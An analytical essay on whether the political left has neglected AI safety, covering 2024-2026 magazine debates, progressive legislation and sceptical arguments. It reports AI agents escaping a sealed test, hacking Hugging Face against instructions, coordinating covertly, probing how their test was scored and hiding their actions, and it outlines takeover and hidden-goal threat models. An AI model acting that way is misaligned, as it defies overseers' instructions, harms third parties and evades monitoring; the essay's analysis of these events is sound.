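# The Left and AI Safety: Why Progressives Have Engaged Little and What a Left Programme Would Require

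## What is the argument that the left has neglected AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. Since at least January 2024, a scattered group of writers, most of them on the left themselves, has accused the left of leaving the field to technology firms, the political right and a philanthropic movement called effective altruism. Here, "the left" and "progressives" both mean the broad range from centre-left parties to socialists. This includes social democrats, the parties and thinkers who seek to tame capitalism through elections, regulation, unions and the welfare state.

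The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the left has neglected AI safety in the socialist magazine Jacobin in January 2024, and summarised the article in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. Joshua Achiam, who works for OpenAI, repeated the argument on social media in 2025. Dan Kagan-Kans made the fullest version of it in February 2026, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. Soon afterwards Bracy, of the progressive advocacy group TechEquity, mostly agreed in *The Critics are Right*. The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman had also made the argument by June, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, and Phillips (2026) made it in Jacobin in September, in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*.

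These writers are puzzled because AI safety seems to fit the left's traditional concerns. A few very rich companies are trying to build machines that can do most human work. Lovely called such a machine "the worker capitalists dream of", since it would need no bathroom breaks, join no union and draw no wages. Socialists have argued about machines and wages since the first factories, so if they have neglected AI safety, that needs explaining.

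### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the firms that build them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were at the frontier, but newer models have since overtaken both. Many frontier models now work as "agents", carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves instead of only answering questions.

Alignment means getting an AI system to act reliably as its developers or users intend. A failure of alignment became known in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing agents in an environment meant to be sealed. The agents had instructions not to go online, but they escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

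Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A program that was better than every living mathematician but worse than the best lawyers or engineers would not qualify. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a call for action from within the British Labour Party, describes it as the AI companies' explicit goal. Critics accept the definition but dispute the conclusions people draw from it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from a European research and advocacy group, calls such systems hypothetical and warns readers not to treat them as inevitable.

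An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be one if the survivors could rebuild.

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. A typical project might test whether a hiring program marks women down. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) sees the two fields as differing mostly in emphasis. He objects to calling AI ethics "near-term" and AI safety "long-term", because many experts expect the dangerous systems within years. Outsiders often confuse the fields. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were near-synonyms until shortly before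 he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, and then found that the two communities "despise each other".

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, for example by comparing how many lives a million dollars would save through malaria nets and through pandemic research. Its donors were early funders of AI safety, which is one reason many on the left distrust the field. Longtermism, a view common in the movement though not required by it, holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist may rank preventing extinction above preventing a disaster with nearly as many deaths, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

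### Who "the left" is

The charge often runs together three groups of people who do different jobs and answer to different audiences.

The argument is mainly a criticism of left-wing writers and academics. Kagan-Kans draws largely on magazines such as n+1 and The Nation and on scholars such as the linguist Emily Bender, who regard chatbots as machines for predicting the next word. These writers and scholars influence what educated progressives believe about AI, but they do not write laws.

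Elected progressives do engage with AI safety, or try to, and Kagan-Kans largely exempts them from this criticism. Politicians left of centre were already "in better shape" than the intellectuals in February 2026. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress on AI regulation, told Kagan-Kans this was because constituents kept bringing up their worries about what AI can do. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. But Sanders and Casar do not speak for their whole side of Congress. The Nation (2025) described the Democratic Party as divided between economic populists who want to rein in the industry and party leaders who are ready to serve it.

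Governing social democratic parties, such as Labour in Britain since July 2024, can impose rules but are also blamed if growth fails. They are tempted to embrace AI, while the magazines are tempted to dismiss it. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) argues that Britain's services economy depends too heavily on American technology investment for Labour to treat AI as a harm to resist. *Towards a social democratic approach to science and technology* (Cullerne Bown, 2025) reports that Labour's technology secretary told MPs in December 2024 that the government would regulate AI as lightly as the Conservatives had. A minister who expects AI to rescue the economy is paying attention to it, but may still neglect its dangers. That would be nearly the opposite of the error made by an essayist who thinks the technology is a fraud, and correcting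 one error would do little to correct the other.

Some of the most important organisations, such as trade unions and campaign groups like Bracy's, fit none of these categories. The division is still useful because it keeps us from treating evidence about one group as evidence about another. We can't infer what Labour does in office from a dismissive essay in n+1, or conclude from the Sanders–Casar bill that the essayists have changed their minds.

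### Four claims, and what would refute them

The argument comes apart into four claims:

1. Frontier AI could do grave harm within years.
2. The left has mostly left the subject to others.
3. Its absence harms both the left and AI policy.
4. A programme that joins AI safety to economic and ecological aims is possible, and would be better than what is on offer.

One can accept some of these claims without the rest. Bracy thinks the left is losing the politics of AI, but says it hardly matters politically whether the technology is about to match human intelligence, since it is already reshaping society. That position is coherent but makes a weaker charge, because if the first claim is false, the left may have mishandled jobs and privacy but has not neglected any catastrophe.

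"Grave harm within years" could mean several different things. A terrorist could use a model to help make a weapon. AI agents could cause damage that nobody ordered. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, describes a slower route, in which people hand over one task after another, each time for good reasons, until human authority is only formal. A superintelligent system might also take control outright.

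Häggström argues for that last possibility from three premises. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world. The second is that people could do this in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless its makers align its goals with human values, it may pursue something else at our expense, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources. The first premise is hard to deny if the brain is seen as a physical information processor, since there is little reason to suppose that evolution reached the upper limit of such thinking. The dispute is therefore about timing and how hard alignment is, and scholars have not settled it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and report that the idea of AI surpassing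 human control "remains highly contested".

The relevant AI systems are those of late 2026. Frontier models now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a working day or more, write most of the code inside leading AI labs, and can find and exploit critical security flaws, as Britain's AI Security Institute reported in April. In the Hugging Face episode, around 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages through a channel they had improvised.

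That record makes the smaller harms easy to believe. It is less direct evidence about a takeover, because the agents showed that they could coordinate and get past a barrier, but ruling people would require much more. Expert opinion adds grounds for concern. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI cites repeated warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists. These are informed guesses, since nobody has measured the probability, but they give a government reason to investigate.

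It would count heavily against the claim if, over several years, far more computing power produced little new ability. It would also count heavily if outside testers with time and full access repeatedly failed to get dangerous help from a model or to slip an agent past its monitors. A stock-market crash would not be enough. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that the real danger to American jobs is the investment bubble, not automation. It may be right about the bubble, but the models would survive a crash. Bregman compares the boom to the railway manias of the nineteenth century, which ruined their investors but left behind tracks that still carry trains.

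The claim that the left has left the subject to others depends heavily on what "the subject" means. If it means AI in general, Bracy's own work comes close to refuting the claim, since TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that presses for AI rules in California. If it means AI safety, testing the claim requires counting the bills, manifesto pledges, research posts and budgets that deal with loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. The claim would fail if such a count, by country and year, showed left-wing actors doing about as much as their rivals. It would also lose most of its force as a criticism of the left if the count showed that everybody had done very little.

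Some writers already dispute this argument. The technology writer Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans within weeks with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. In September 2026 a conservative magazine published *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026), which credited the left and urged Americans not to let polarisation stop them thinking carefully about the technology. Lovely, Kagan-Kans, Bracy and Bregman all made the charge before the Hugging Face break-in became public and before the Sanders–Casar bill, so it may have been fair at the time but out of date by the autumn.

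**Harm to the left and to policy.** Kagan-Kans quotes Achiam's argument that the left loses out because whoever reaches a big problem first gets to set the terms on which everyone else debates it. Policy suffers too, because people who think AI is a confidence trick will want to expose it and see no point in drafting a treaty to slow a race to superintelligence or working out how a basic income should operate. Kagan-Kans also cites a trade association of political consultants, which reports that 44 percent of Republican consultants use AI for work daily, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. This difference in use does not show that anyone lost an election or got a worse law because of it.

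It would be evidence against the claim if parties that treat AI mainly as a matter of corporate abuse won votes and passed rules, because the left would then have lost little by ignoring superintelligence. Bracy concedes that the left has gained some ground with the public, largely because of the industry's own conduct. The policy half of the claim would fail if laws written without the left proved as strict and as fair as laws written with it. It would fail more badly if the left's involvement made AI safety a partisan issue and so blocked legislation that both sides might have supported. Comparing American states, or European countries, would test this far better than quoting magazines would.

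*Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (Hughes, 2026) treats existential risk from AI, the climate crisis and the power of oligarchs as one problem of democratic control. Bregman closes by demanding safety standards and a share of the wealth. These statements show that one person can advocate these aims together, but that was already fairly clear.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that majorities in 11 countries want an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranges from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. Respondents wanted the strictest workplace rules when AI cut jobs without raising profits, and looser rules when new jobs accompanied the losses. Radical-right voters reacted to the effect on jobs as strongly as anyone. But the fieldwork dates from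 spring 2024, and voters who want an AI regulator don't necessarily support climate policy or public ownership.

A single programme would fail if its parts conflicted in practice. A state that funds its welfare budget from AI profits has a reason not to restrict the labs. Data centres built quickly for independence from America need electricity that may not be clean. Proponents already disagree. Bregman wants fast permits for data centres and calls a moratorium the wrong answer, while the Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI research until the United States has a new safety regime.

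*Acceleration is not a strategy*, from the centre-left British think tank IPPR, judged in April 2026 that policy had so far been "too timid". "Better than what is on offer" is therefore a low standard, and a narrow safety law that took no view on ownership or climate might meet it too. If such a law passed more easily and prevented as much harm, the case for the larger left programme would have to rest on its economic and ecological merits alone.

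## Has the left in fact neglected AI safety?

Whether the left has neglected AI safety depends on the group and the period. Left-wing magazines, campaign groups and members of Congress have treated the issue differently from one another, and the leading progressives in Congress changed their approach a great deal between October 2025 and December 2026.

### What the magazines printed

Most of the evidence against the magazines comes from Dan Kagan-Kans's February 2026 essay in Transformer. Kagan-Kans quotes passages from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and all four make much the same point, that a chatbot predicts or rearranges words and understands nothing. A writer in The Nation compared what AI "knows" to a calculator's knowledge that 2 plus 3 is 5. Another, in The New York Review, called chatbots plagiarists.

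In autumn 2025, n+1 went further and predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that progress, "already slowing", would stall. Within weeks companies released Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those. This prediction is the most damaging part of the essay because it shows how disbelief can lead to neglect. An editor who expects a technology to stall has little reason to commission an article about what happens if it keeps improving.

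Kagan-Kans thinks conservative magazines do better, and he finds nothing on the left to match the philosophical depth of The New Atlantis. But the two passages he quotes show only that some conservatives believe the technology works. One writer in Commentary expects people to grow more comfortable with the idea that these models "think", and another in American Affairs suggests that AI could multiply the powers of a well-trained mind. Neither writer is worrying about losing control of AI. The survey in which more Republican than Democratic consultants used AI daily has the same weakness, since drafting fundraising emails with a chatbot is not engaging with AI safety.

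Kagan-Kans also chose the quotations himself, and gives no count of articles or rule for picking them. Jacobin is not among the four magazines, although it put Garrison Lovely's article on extinction risk on its cover two years earlier. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, Lovely likened the present to "unelected techno-capitalists" drafting a constitution for a powerful new country. He added that "by and large" the left wasn't seriously engaging, so Jacobin may be an exception, as Kagan-Kans would say.

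A fair test would compare every article on AI in several left-wing and several right-wing magazines over the same two years. Readers who did not know where an article came from would record whether its author took AI's growing abilities seriously and, separately, whether the author discussed catastrophic harm. Nobody appears to have published such a count. The quotations show that dismissal was easy to find in prominent left-wing magazines, but without that count we can't tell whether it was more common there than elsewhere, or whether the right wrote any more about catastrophe.

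Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, has spent decades trying to discuss advanced AI in left-leaning intellectual circles. He told Kagan-Kans that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. This is one man's experience, but it suggests that some on the left avoid the subject because they distrust the people who raise it.

Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at The New York Times, criticised the left more for incoherence about AI than for silence in *The left need sharper AI politics* (2026). He called left-wing talk about AI "a collection of irritable mental gestures". He heard complaints about data centres' water and energy use, and claims that AI is useless alongside warnings that plutocrats will use it to oppress everyone. He also heard appeals to humanist, socialist or safety-minded alternatives, with little agenda behind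 them.

Douthat wants the left to decide whether to fight to preserve human jobs, even inefficient ones, or to let the machines work and tax the proceeds to pay everyone an income. He notes that preserving jobs might also guard against a rogue AI, since people would stay in charge of the systems. The writer Freddie deBoer had objected to an earlier Douthat column, arguing that a real upheaval won't need anyone shouting about it beforehand. Douthat replied that it might arrive as a flood instead of a slowly rising sea. His reply is more convincing for safety than for employment, because a government can compensate workers after a wave of layoffs but may have no second chance after losing control of an AI system. Douthat's description of the left, though, rests on what he openly presents as a generalisation.

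### Strikes, state laws and data centres

In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Brian Merchant says he thinks Kagan-Kans overlooks what people on the left have done about AI. Hollywood's actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, in part to stop executives from using AI against them. Progressives in California campaigned for a "No Robo Bosses Act", and artists attacked the use of their work to train image generators. Merchant concedes that AI executives helped the left's case by announcing that they meant to automate the world's jobs. He suspects that people accuse the left of ignorance to change the terms of the debate. Aftermath, a left-leaning website, adopted his view that most of this conversation serves as advertising.

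His best evidence is the fight over data centres. In the summer of 2026 Merchant told Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, that at one point about 30 percent of the projects that met sustained opposition were cancelled. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, of 75 projects worth $130 billion that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. That was roughly as many projects as in all of 2025.

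These were less clearly victories for the left. Merchant describes the movement as "not left-right". In Prince William County, Virginia, the opponents who defeated a huge project included homeowners and a historical association that wanted to protect a battlefield. According to TechYes, Data Center Watch found that 55 percent of the politicians who publicly opposed large projects were Republicans. Left-wing organisers joined a popular movement and helped it win, but they share the credit with others, including cattle ranchers and Fox News viewers.

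Most of these people were objecting to higher electricity bills and the loss of water and land, not trying to prevent a catastrophe. Their success could slow the growth of compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models, but only if the companies don't build elsewhere instead.

In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a conversation with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Merchant argued that the history of automation has depended more on what managers can do with a machine than on how powerful it is. They discuss the "wide frame" of the early nineteenth century. Knitters had made each stocking in one piece, but the wide frame let less skilled workers produce cloth quickly and stitch it together. These stockings soon fell apart, but they were cheap enough to ruin the craftsmen. Merchant thinks AI is doing the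 same to illustrators and translators. When Bateman pressed him on China's future AI, he said he worries far more about the violence AI already makes easier, such as the use of software to pick military targets.

This is a strong argument about jobs, since a mediocre program can put a translator out of work if clients accept mediocre translations. But it does not apply to the dangers that AI safety researchers study, because whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or evade the people monitoring it, depends directly on how capable it is. Merchant told Hayes that the people in Silicon Valley who fear models going "off the rails" aren't really concerned about the harms that he and Hayes care about, but Merchant himself has little concern for the dangers those people fear.

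Merchant and Kagan-Kans are partly measuring different things, so both could be right. Merchant looks for engagement with AI and finds a great deal. Kagan-Kans mainly asks whether the left believes that AI will become much more powerful and has thought about what follows, and he finds little sign of either. The *AI Accountability Agenda*, from the office of Democratic Senator Markey, is a good example of what Merchant counts. It describes how a 63-year-old delivery driver learned from an automated email in 2021 that he had lost his job, tried to appeal, and got more automated emails. Markey's remedy is a bill to stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems for such decisions. This is serious work on AI, but it would be just as necessary if AI never improved.

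### Bracy's complaint about the story

Catherine Bracy read both men and sided mostly with the critics, though she agreed with Merchant that the left is not losing as badly as they think. She complains that progressives understand the economics of AI but can't make anyone feel anything about it. "Our work lacks soul", she writes. Campaigners talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" to parents wondering what a chatbot is doing to their child. Bracy heard the most compelling argument for regulating AI from Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, in an interview with Douthat. She admires what Sanders, Senator Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg have said about AI and human dignity, but thinks their messages don't connect and that the advocacy groups haven't taken them up.

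Part of the trouble is money. Bracy says that conservative groups and AI safety groups both have more of it, and complains that the safety groups are hardest on her own side. Another part is isolation. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, held a conference in New Orleans for people from across the political spectrum. Although Bracy heads a group that leads a broad coalition, she says she had never met 97 percent of the people in the room, who included religious leaders and parents whose children had died after using chatbots.

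Bracy writes from experience and does not measure what a better story would achieve. A campaign about childhood and human dignity might leave out loss of control as completely as a campaign about wages does. Still, her account helps explain how a movement can win fights over AI, as Merchant says, without a common position on where the technology is going.

### Elected progressives, October 2025 to December 2026

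Sanders began with jobs, releasing a report on 6 October 2025 that warned AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. His office's announcement, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, listed remedies including a 32-hour week, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on company boards. None of the findings or remedies in the announcement concerned loss of control over AI.

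Two months later Sanders had added existential risk. He had held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, who told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. On 2 December Sanders asked in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* whether AI was "an existential threat to human control of the planet". He raised this question last, after jobs, privacy, teenagers' friendships with chatbots, electricity and robot soldiers.

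Later that month Sanders called for a national halt to building data centres, probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). His stated reasons then were employment and children's development. In the same month, more than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch, asked Congress for a moratorium, and their concerns included electricity bills (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

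Other progressives were still raising other concerns. At a November hearing on chatbots, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had warned of "a massive economic bubble" and a threat to stability like that of 2008, The Independent reported. Kagan-Kans's description of Sanders as a lonely voice was therefore reasonable when he published it in February.

It soon needed revising, because on 25 March 2026 Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill. The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* takes up both the campaign that Merchant admires and the danger that Kagan-Kans wanted the left to face. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws requiring federal review of AI products before release, partly to protect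 "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to legislate to share the industry's gains and give local communities a veto. The bill's findings include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and a call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence.

The bill opens with a list of ten people who have warned about AI. Nine of them run or founded companies, and none is a trade unionist or left-wing thinker. The left's own ideas, such as union jobs and shared wealth, appear in the conditions for lifting the moratorium, while the account of the danger comes from executives and scientists. This gives some support to Joshua Achiam's warning that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the terms for everyone else, though it also shows that a politician can accept other people's account of a problem and still propose his own remedy.

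By spring Sanders was treating extinction as a subject of its own. On 29 April he brought together American and Chinese researchers, some by video link, to discuss AI as an existential risk for about 75 minutes. The speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting foreigners to tell America how to regulate. Responsible Statecraft reported that the audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, so the subject had at least some following on the left beyond Sanders. In his May *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders urged the two governments to let scientists agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour.

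All this came before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the pace quickened afterwards. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the break-in. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that no one from the leading AI companies was due to speak, whereas Senate forums in 2023 had asked technology executives which rules they could accept.

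By then Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had joined Sanders. On 3 September they announced their plan to ban superintelligence, following what Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, described as a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. They unveiled the bill on 23 September, the same day that Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The left-wing site Common Dreams said in the headline of its article, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), that the technology "Could Kill Countless Numbers of People".

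The two sponsors continued to press for action on AI. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

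### Which parts of the charge still hold

Sanders has addressed the danger of losing control of AI since December 2025, and Casar, the head of the Progressive Caucus, has done so since September 2026 at the latest. But the same few names recur throughout this history. Earlier in 2026, Casar said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and advised them to become "AI populists" who stand with working people against a few billionaires, which is mostly an economic message. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives want the party's possible presidential candidates to take up the ban. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now", Sanders said, which implies that most of them hadn't.

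Democrats who are not progressives have also acted on AI, for different reasons. New York became the first state to impose a data centre moratorium after Governor Kathy Hochul worked with Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator. Axios, in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), treats the pair as an example of the split between centrist and progressive Democrats, and says they have only begun to reconcile their approaches to AI.

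The charge of neglect is more accurate for campaigners than for writers. The largest efforts that Merchant and Bracy describe concern work, privacy, children, electricity and land, and they barely address loss of control. The charge was fair to the magazines Kagan-Kans quoted when he quoted them, but Jacobin has now published the opposite view at least twice. Merchant's interviews from the summer of 2026 show that a well-informed left-wing critic can still rank the danger low without having overlooked it, though that judgement is open to dispute.

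It is also hard to call the left uniquely negligent when Congress as a whole had discussed AI for three years without passing a federal law, as The Next Web observed in September. President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight that even some AI company chiefs supported. By then Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group called the Alliance for Secure AI, had told Roll Call, in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that the progressives Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously. But he declined to endorse their ban because he wanted something "more measured".

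## Why do many on the left doubt that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?

Some of the left's best-known critics of the AI industry think Sanders has fallen for its advertising. Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, backs the senator's data centre moratorium but rejects much of his reasoning. Marx borrows the phrase "autocomplete on steroids" to describe chatbots and says they don't think. Marx also says that the promised productivity gains aren't arriving, and that companies encourage talk of existential danger because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts from the harm people already feel.

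These are separate claims about how the models work, what they are worth to business, and who gains when people fear them. A model that understands nothing could still help a terrorist, and a company could go bankrupt even if its software worked.

### The parrot and the octopus

The first doubt usually comes with the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", based on how likely the forms are to go together and without reference to meaning.

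The theory behind the phrase came a year earlier, in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. They write meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding is getting from *e* to *i*. For example, "Open the window!" is a string of letters paired with somebody's wish for fresh air. They argue that a model trained only to predict strings gets many *e*'s but never an *i*, so it can't learn the pairing from its training. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more *e*'s.

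They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what a coconut is, and can only reply with the kind of praise that usually follows such messages. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help her.

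The octopus argument has two conclusions. The first is that the octopus doesn't understand English. This follows from how Bender and Koller define understanding and from what the octopus has seen, so no performance, however good, could refute it. The second is a prediction that the octopus will fail at new problems, because people keep thinking of new things to say and nobody can memorise a reply to every one. The prediction looked right in 2019. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

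The prediction has since failed, and AI's recent results in mathematics are hard to describe as rearranging other people's sentences. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

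A defender of the argument could answer that these models have learned from more than form. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on tasks that supply information about meaning, and accept that a model equipped to interpret software tests, which pair a program's inputs with the right outputs, would have "partial grounding". Developers now train models on human ratings of their answers and on step-by-step problem solving, as Transformer points out. So either today's models fall outside the argument, or they do all this without understanding anything. Either way, the argument does not limit what they can do.

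A program may be able to do a task well without understanding it, and Bender and Koller came close to saying so themselves. They considered programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. If such programs ever became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they wrote, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Finding a flaw in a bank's software may not require it either. Mounk uses chess as an example in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, whether or not it understood the game.

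Marx's complaint about "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact, is better founded. But the rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, reported in autumn 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4 percent. Hallucination is still common, but it isn't a fixed property of the technology.

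Software can be dangerous because it is unreliable. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write up the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding party when officials checked the report and called off the operation. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) warned that people would trust fluent text too readily and that someone would deliberately misuse that fluency, so taking "parrot" to mean that AI is harmless reverses the paper's argument.

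### Goals, thermostats and the Hugging Face break-in

The British socialist writer Richard Seymour has a better argument against the risk of extinction in particular. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he opposes a theory much like Häggström's, with the addition that a system might pick up an unintended goal in training and hide it until it could act. Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers may talk as if it had them because this helps to predict its output, but he argues that such a goal is only a pattern an observer has noticed, which can't cause anything or give rise to further goals.

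This is a fair warning against loose talk, but the theory only requires systems that find their own intermediate steps towards a result, including steps their makers have forbidden. Such systems don't need goals in Seymour's full sense, and people can check whether they exist.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began in a cybersecurity test of AI agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Phillips writes that the agents tried to hide what they had done, and that Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had escaped test environments and reached outside networks.

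Finding out how a test is marked is a natural step towards a high score, and the agents took that step against instructions. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether we call this a goal or a regularity in a program's output. The comparison with a thermostat is poor because a thermostat doesn't search for another boiler if you disconnect the first.

The incident is weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking a test that called for skill at breaking into computers, and their goal seems to have been a high score rather than anyone's death. Breaking into a company's systems is also much easier than surviving a determined effort to shut you down. But the break-in does support two assumptions that the extinction argument relies on and that sceptics used to dismiss as science fiction: that capable agents will sometimes ignore a direct instruction, and that they can cooperate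 without the people in charge noticing in time.

Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked that September how AI was supposed to kill everyone, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a virus. The question is reasonable, and advocates often answer it vaguely. Bregman answers more concretely that a person could make the virus with AI's help. An AI company hired David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, to test a chatbot before release. The chatbot's advice on making and spreading a dangerous pathogen shook him so badly that he went for a walk to clear his head. In another test, ChatGPT beat 94 percent of virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory work in their own field. Bregman also cites the Japanese cult that killed twelve people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists, but it tried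 and failed to obtain Ebola.

An exam doesn't test whether a novice could do the lab work, and one expert's alarm is an anecdote. Even if both are good guides, they support only the claim that an attack could be far deadlier than the cult's. Robinson asked about killing everyone on Earth, and the case for that possibility still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

### Overvalued companies and working machines

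In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They expect AI to make jobs worse without replacing the people who do them.

The science fiction writer and activist Cory Doctorow has a more detailed economic theory. In a December 2025 speech, he said that AI companies promise investors that employers will replace workers with AI, keep half of each worker's salary and pay the other half to the AI company (Willison, 2025). He argues on his blog that AI can't do these workers' jobs, but that a salesman can persuade their employers it can (Pluralistic, 2025). When the bubble bursts, he predicts, the owners will switch off their loss-making models, and nobody will be left to do the work because the replaced workers will have retired or retrained.

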